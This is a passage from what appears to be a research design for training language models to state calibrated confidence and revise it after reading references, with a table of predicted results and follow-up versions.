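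The second measure assumes that the model's starting confidence is calibrated. If the model is overconfident, references will contradict its answers more often than that confidence implies, so its confidence will fall on average even if it reads each reference correctly.

The results would count for or against each part of the argument as follows.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
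|---|---|---|
| A marker has no meaning until training gives it one | Before training and without an instruction, the new token's probability is unrelated to errors | It already separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Ordinary post-training does not tie the marker to errors | In the marker-only version, the marker separates right from wrong no better than it did in the starting model with the same instruction | It separates them as well as in the version with both |
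| Accurate doubt need not bring the right revision | The version with both is accurate at first but revises by the wrong amount | Its revisions are the right size for both references, without practice at revising |
| A marker alone does not produce calibrated revision | The marker-only version revises no better than the plain one | It revises as well as the version with both |
| A signal tied to real errors improves doubt | Both versions with the real calibration reward beat the plain, marker-only and shuffled ones on new subjects | The shuffled version does just as well, or the advantage disappears on new subjects |

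The marker-only version stands in for ordinary post-training, but it is rewarded only for correctness. Fully testing the claim about post-training would require another version trained on human preferences.

The design can show that a calibration reward helps, but not that one is necessary, because pretraining has already scored every version's predictions against real text and some other signal might also work. A sixth version could test one such signal by replacing the Brier score with the training that Kim and colleagues used, which makes a model's early predictions match its later ones.

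If the version with both ingredients states accurate confidence at first but revises badly, the researchers could train another version, using a Brier score to grade its confidence after every reference it reads. If that version revised correctly on new subjects, the earlier failure would have come from scoring only the first answer. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be how the model represents or weighs evidence.
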